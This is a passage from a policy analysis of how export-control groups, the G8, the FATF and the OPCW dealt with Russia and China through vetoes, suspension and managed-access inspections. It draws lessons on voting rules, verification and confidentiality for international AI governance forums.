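Members could still agree on smaller matters. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Many of the recent changes relaxed controls, and Russia has little reason to veto changes that make goods easier to sell. For example, members doubled the power above which one common type of industrial laser needs a licence, from 1 to 2 kilowatts, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

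The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports, also works by consensus but does not include Russia. SIPRI reported that the group adopted strong language condemning the invasion of Ukraine. More recently, the group extended its controls on machines that build DNA to those that can make chains longer than 500 bases, where the limit had been 1,500. It also added a chemical that can be used to make weapons. This suggests that Russia's absence makes agreement easier, though the two groups deal with different technologies and their proposals may not have been equally contentious.

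Although Russia could block decisions at Wassenaar, SIPRI says members still used the forum to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that European governments later adopted on their own. Russian delegates could presumably hear at least part of these discussions, including which technologies worried the others most. But governments publish their control lists, so any advance notice was useful for months rather than years.

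### Working around the veto

In 2024 governments began to adopt the blocked controls on their own. France introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February, followed by Britain in March and Canada in June. In September the United States added an incentive for others to join. American exporters can send a technology without an individual licence to a country that controls it as the United States does. CSIS counted 11 countries that qualified for this exemption for at least some of 24 technologies.

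The European Union had a harder problem because goods move freely inside it. A company could send a quantum computer from a member state that controlled its export to one that did not, and export it from there. The EU had a common control list, but it could normally add an item only if its members had accepted an international commitment to control it, and Russia's veto prevented such commitments.

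The European Commission proposed that the member states accept the commitments among themselves. On 23 May 2025 the states reported that all of them had done so, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The EU controls took effect that November, 21 months after France's. Britain adopted similar controls in December, according to *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

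The EU used the same method again in November 2026, this time for hardware that AI companies need. Its earlier controls covered chips that score at least 6,000 on a measure of peak computing power. They now extend to data-centre chips that score as low as 1,600, if their computing power per square millimetre is high enough. According to the National Law Review, the update also covers more of the equipment for making advanced chips. Russia had a veto at Wassenaar throughout and could not stop any of these controls, but it did delay common European rules and leave exporters with conflicting national ones in the meantime.

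Some governments would rather continue without Russia, as "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS points out that the group has no procedure for expelling a member, and that all 42 members, including Russia, would have to consent to an expulsion. Other members might leave with Russia. A new group would also have to replace lists that many countries, including non-members such as Singapore and Israel, have written into their laws. European governments worry that Washington would use a new group against China.

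The United States has also lost some interest in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to the group's meetings. A founding member's absence can weaken a body, as can a rival's objections.

Keeping a rival out also carries risks, as China shows. It applied to join Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile group in the 2000s, but members distrusted its record on arms exports and it gradually lost interest. Since 2023 it has built up its own export controls, including on critical minerals, that go far beyond the lists those groups agreed. SIPRI suggests that members review China's applications, because even small steps towards including it might encourage restraint. That is possible, but China uses its controls mainly to retaliate against American restrictions and in other disputes, which membership would not settle. Admitting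 China would also give Wassenaar another member with a reason to use its veto.

### Russia and the G8

The G7 countries brought Russia into their summits in the 1990s, partly to encourage its political and economic reforms. Their finance ministers continued to meet as the G7, so Russia was only partly included even as a member of the G8.

In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven G8 leaders suspended its participation in the group. They skipped the summit Russia was due to host in Sochi and met in Brussels instead. They needed no legal procedure because the G8 was an informal club without a treaty or a secretariat.

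The remaining members found it easier to agree, especially on Russia. They coordinated sanctions in 2014 and capped the price of Russian oil after the full-scale invasion of 2022. In 2024 they agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the earnings on frozen Russian assets. They could not have planned any of this with Vladimir Putin present, but they could have done so at a separate meeting.

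Suspension did not improve Russia's conduct. Russia kept Crimea, supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine and invaded the rest of the country eight years later. It is hard to believe Donald Trump's June 2025 argument that there would have been no war if Russia had stayed in the group, because Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 as a G8 member and seized Crimea while preparing to host a G8 summit. Membership and suspension both seem to have mattered little to Moscow compared with what it thought it could gain.

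The G7 countries lost a regular meeting with Russia's president, but the loss mattered less because they could still see him at the G20 and send diplomats to the UN.

### Russia and the Financial Action Task Force

The FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. This was the first time it had suspended a member, according to a note by the law firm Orrick, *FATF suspends Russia’s task force membership* (2023). The FATF condemned the war (FATF 2023) and said in its decision that Russia's actions were a "gross violation" of members' commitment to cooperation and mutual respect, as quoted in Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership*. Members had first restricted Russia's participation in June 2022, when they removed its leadership roles and its part in most important decisions.

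Russia lost its rights in the FATF when it was suspended, but it still had to follow the body's standards and pay its dues. It also kept its place in a regional affiliate that covers China, India and much of the former Soviet Union. The FATF could therefore continue to judge Russia's controls on money laundering after taking away its vote.

The FATF continued to write standards and check whether countries followed them, much as it had before it suspended Russia. Ukraine wanted members to go further and blacklist Russia, which would have been a signal to banks around the world to treat Russian transactions as high-risk. Members did not agree to this in the two years after the suspension.

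Russia's conduct showed no sign of improvement a year later. FATF (2024) warned of Russia's growing financial links with countries subject to its strictest measures, and of cyber and ransomware attacks. But Russia was seeking money and weapons for a war, and would probably have done so with or without a seat.

The FATF had more influence over Russia when Russia was outside the group and wanted to join. In June 2000 the FATF listed Russia as uncooperative. Russia passed a law against money laundering and set up a financial intelligence agency in 2001, left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. Supporters of starting with a small club expect exclusion to work this way. It worked because Russian banks wanted access to foreign markets and the FATF had told Russia what it needed to do. China has no comparable reason to want a seat in the International Network, and nobody has given it a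 list of conditions.

### Chemical weapons inspectors and managed access

Russia has remained in the OPCW, even though its officers tried to break into the organisation's network from a hotel car park in 2018. It cannot block the OPCW as it blocks Wassenaar, because OPCW members can make decisions by vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In November 2023 Russia failed to win enough votes for its usual seat on the Executive Council, which oversees the organisation's work. Losing the seat reduced Russia's influence, but it must still accept inspections.

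The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The site might be a military base or a company's laboratory that holds many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention therefore provides for "managed access", in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the following procedure.

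- Request. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Nobody from either country may serve on the team, though the accuser can send an observer, who sees only what the host allows.

- Boundary. If the host dislikes the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site, it must propose another that includes the whole requested area. They can argue about it for up to 72 hours at the site, after which the host's version stands.

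- Exits. In the meantime, the inspectors log and photograph traffic leaving the site. They may check most departing vehicles, but not people or private cars.

- Entry. The host must give access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. That allows 36 hours to reach the site and 72 to argue about the boundary.

- Protection. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of opening them all.

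- Other proof. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. It could lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

- Departure and report. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The host sees a draft of the report and can ask the organisation not to circulate unrelated secrets to other members.

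Sampling buildings shows how the compromise works. Suppose one of 20 buildings contains an illegal laboratory and the inspectors may choose five. They have a 25% chance of finding it, and the host can't know in advance which five they will pick. That risk may be enough to deter a state that has a lot to lose, while 15 buildings stay closed.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says that a separate annex on confidential information is as binding as the rest of the Convention. The organisation's staff must therefore follow treaty rules when they handle secrets.

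Managed access for these inspections is largely untested, because no government has publicly requested such an inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. A government may fear that finding nothing would embarrass it, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return. The OPCW routinely inspects declared sites, so it has plenty of experience working at sites that hold secrets, but less experience entering a site where the host has something to hide.

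The procedure would need changes for AI. Chemical weapons are bulky and leave traces, so a violator may not be able to hide the evidence during a delay of four and a half days. A company could delete the records of a forbidden training run within minutes, or an employee could carry them past inspectors on a memory stick. Sealed meters that record computing work before anyone requests an inspection would be more useful than guards at the site's exits.

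### When secrecy helps

Inspectors also need information from governments. If a state learns from an informant that a rival is cheating, it may keep quiet, because an accusation could expose the informant. A company with evidence of unfair treatment abroad may hold it back to protect its commercial secrets. Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can receive, check and act on the evidence without releasing it widely.

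The *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (2021), in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, describes research that tested the argument on nuclear weapons, trade, war crimes and foreign investment, using interviews and data on how 106 organisations handle sensitive information. For the International Atomic Energy Agency, the research found that better protection of intelligence led governments to share more of it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency's inspection powers also changed in those years, and the Cold War ended, among other changes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The increase in sharing is easier to attribute to the new protections than the fall in suspected facilities is.

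The International Atomic Energy Agency's members include Russia, China and Iran, but a government can give evidence to the agency's staff without giving it to every member. This qualifies the usual argument that a rival's presence makes others less candid. In an AI forum, an institute could tell a small permanent staff that a model helps people make pathogens, and the staff could warn other members of the danger without sharing the test that revealed it.

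Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that governments with the best intelligence gain influence over what the organisation investigates. An accused state cannot easily answer evidence it is not allowed to see. Chinese officials would have reason to worry about an AI body that relied on secret American reports about Chinese companies.

### How the Iraq inspections failed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission had few resources of its own, so governments lent it inspectors, and the United States supplied flights by a U-2 spy plane and much of the intelligence. The inspectors needed this help to find documents and equipment that Iraq was hiding.

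By the mid-1990s, inspectors from the UN Special Commission were listening to Iraqi security forces' radio traffic to learn how they moved things before an inspection. The recordings were also useful to Saddam Hussein's enemies, because the same forces guarded him. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the Commission's cameras, without the Commission's knowledge. American officials maintained that the eavesdropping was meant to help the inspectors.

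By then the inspections had collapsed. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the targets belonged to security organisations that the inspectors had been investigating. Iraq refused to let the Commission back, and no UN weapons inspectors worked there for almost four years. Spying was only part of the cause, since Saddam had obstructed the inspectors long before the press reports, but it allowed him to accuse them truthfully.

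In December 1999, the Security Council replaced the Commission with a body whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. These changes addressed the two main weaknesses but left the inspectors with less help from intelligence services.

In this case a powerful member abused its access to spy on the state under inspection. Rules aimed only at keeping a rival's spies out would not have prevented this. An AI forum that wanted China to open its data centres would have to show that whoever supplied the inspectors and meters could not use them to collect any other information.

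### How AI forums compare

| Body | Can one member block a decision? | Legal duties | Most sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Yes | None by treaty | Plans for denying technology to the Soviet bloc |
| Wassenaar | Yes | None by treaty | Arms transfers and proposals for new controls |
| G8 | In practice, yes | None | Leaders' private bargaining |
| FATF | Not usually | Standards backed by a blacklist | Weaknesses in national defences against dirty money |
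| OPCW | No | Binding treaty | Findings from military and industrial sites |
| AI summits | No, each government chooses whether to sign | None | Political bargaining |
| International Network | It has published no formal voting rule | None | Test methods and unpublished results |

A rival's power to obstruct a body depends mostly on the voting rule. Russia has done much more damage to Wassenaar, where it has a veto, than to the OPCW, where it can be outvoted. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. AI summits already avoid the problem of obstruction. In Seoul, ministers published a statement that China did not sign. If the International Network ever admitted China, its members would be wise to agree first on majority voting and a procedure for suspension. Wassenaar has no way to expel a member and cannot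 now add one without Russia's consent.

Governments lose more by removing a rival from a body that imposes legal duties on its members. If the OPCW's members drove Russia out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would give up their right to inspect its chemical plants. The G8 gave its members no such right. AI forums are much more like the G8 at present, so excluding China from one would mean losing contact and influence, but no power to check what it does. That would change if governments agreed on binding limits or compulsory incident reports, because the states they most wanted to bind would then have to take part.

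The International Network's main difference from the bodies that have kept a rival is the sensitivity of the information its members share. The OPCW handles industrial and military secrets with Russia as a member, but its own inspectors collect them and treaty rules limit what other governments receive. The Network has no permanent international staff to do this, and when its institutes compared code and test records in joint exercises, they sent them directly to each other.
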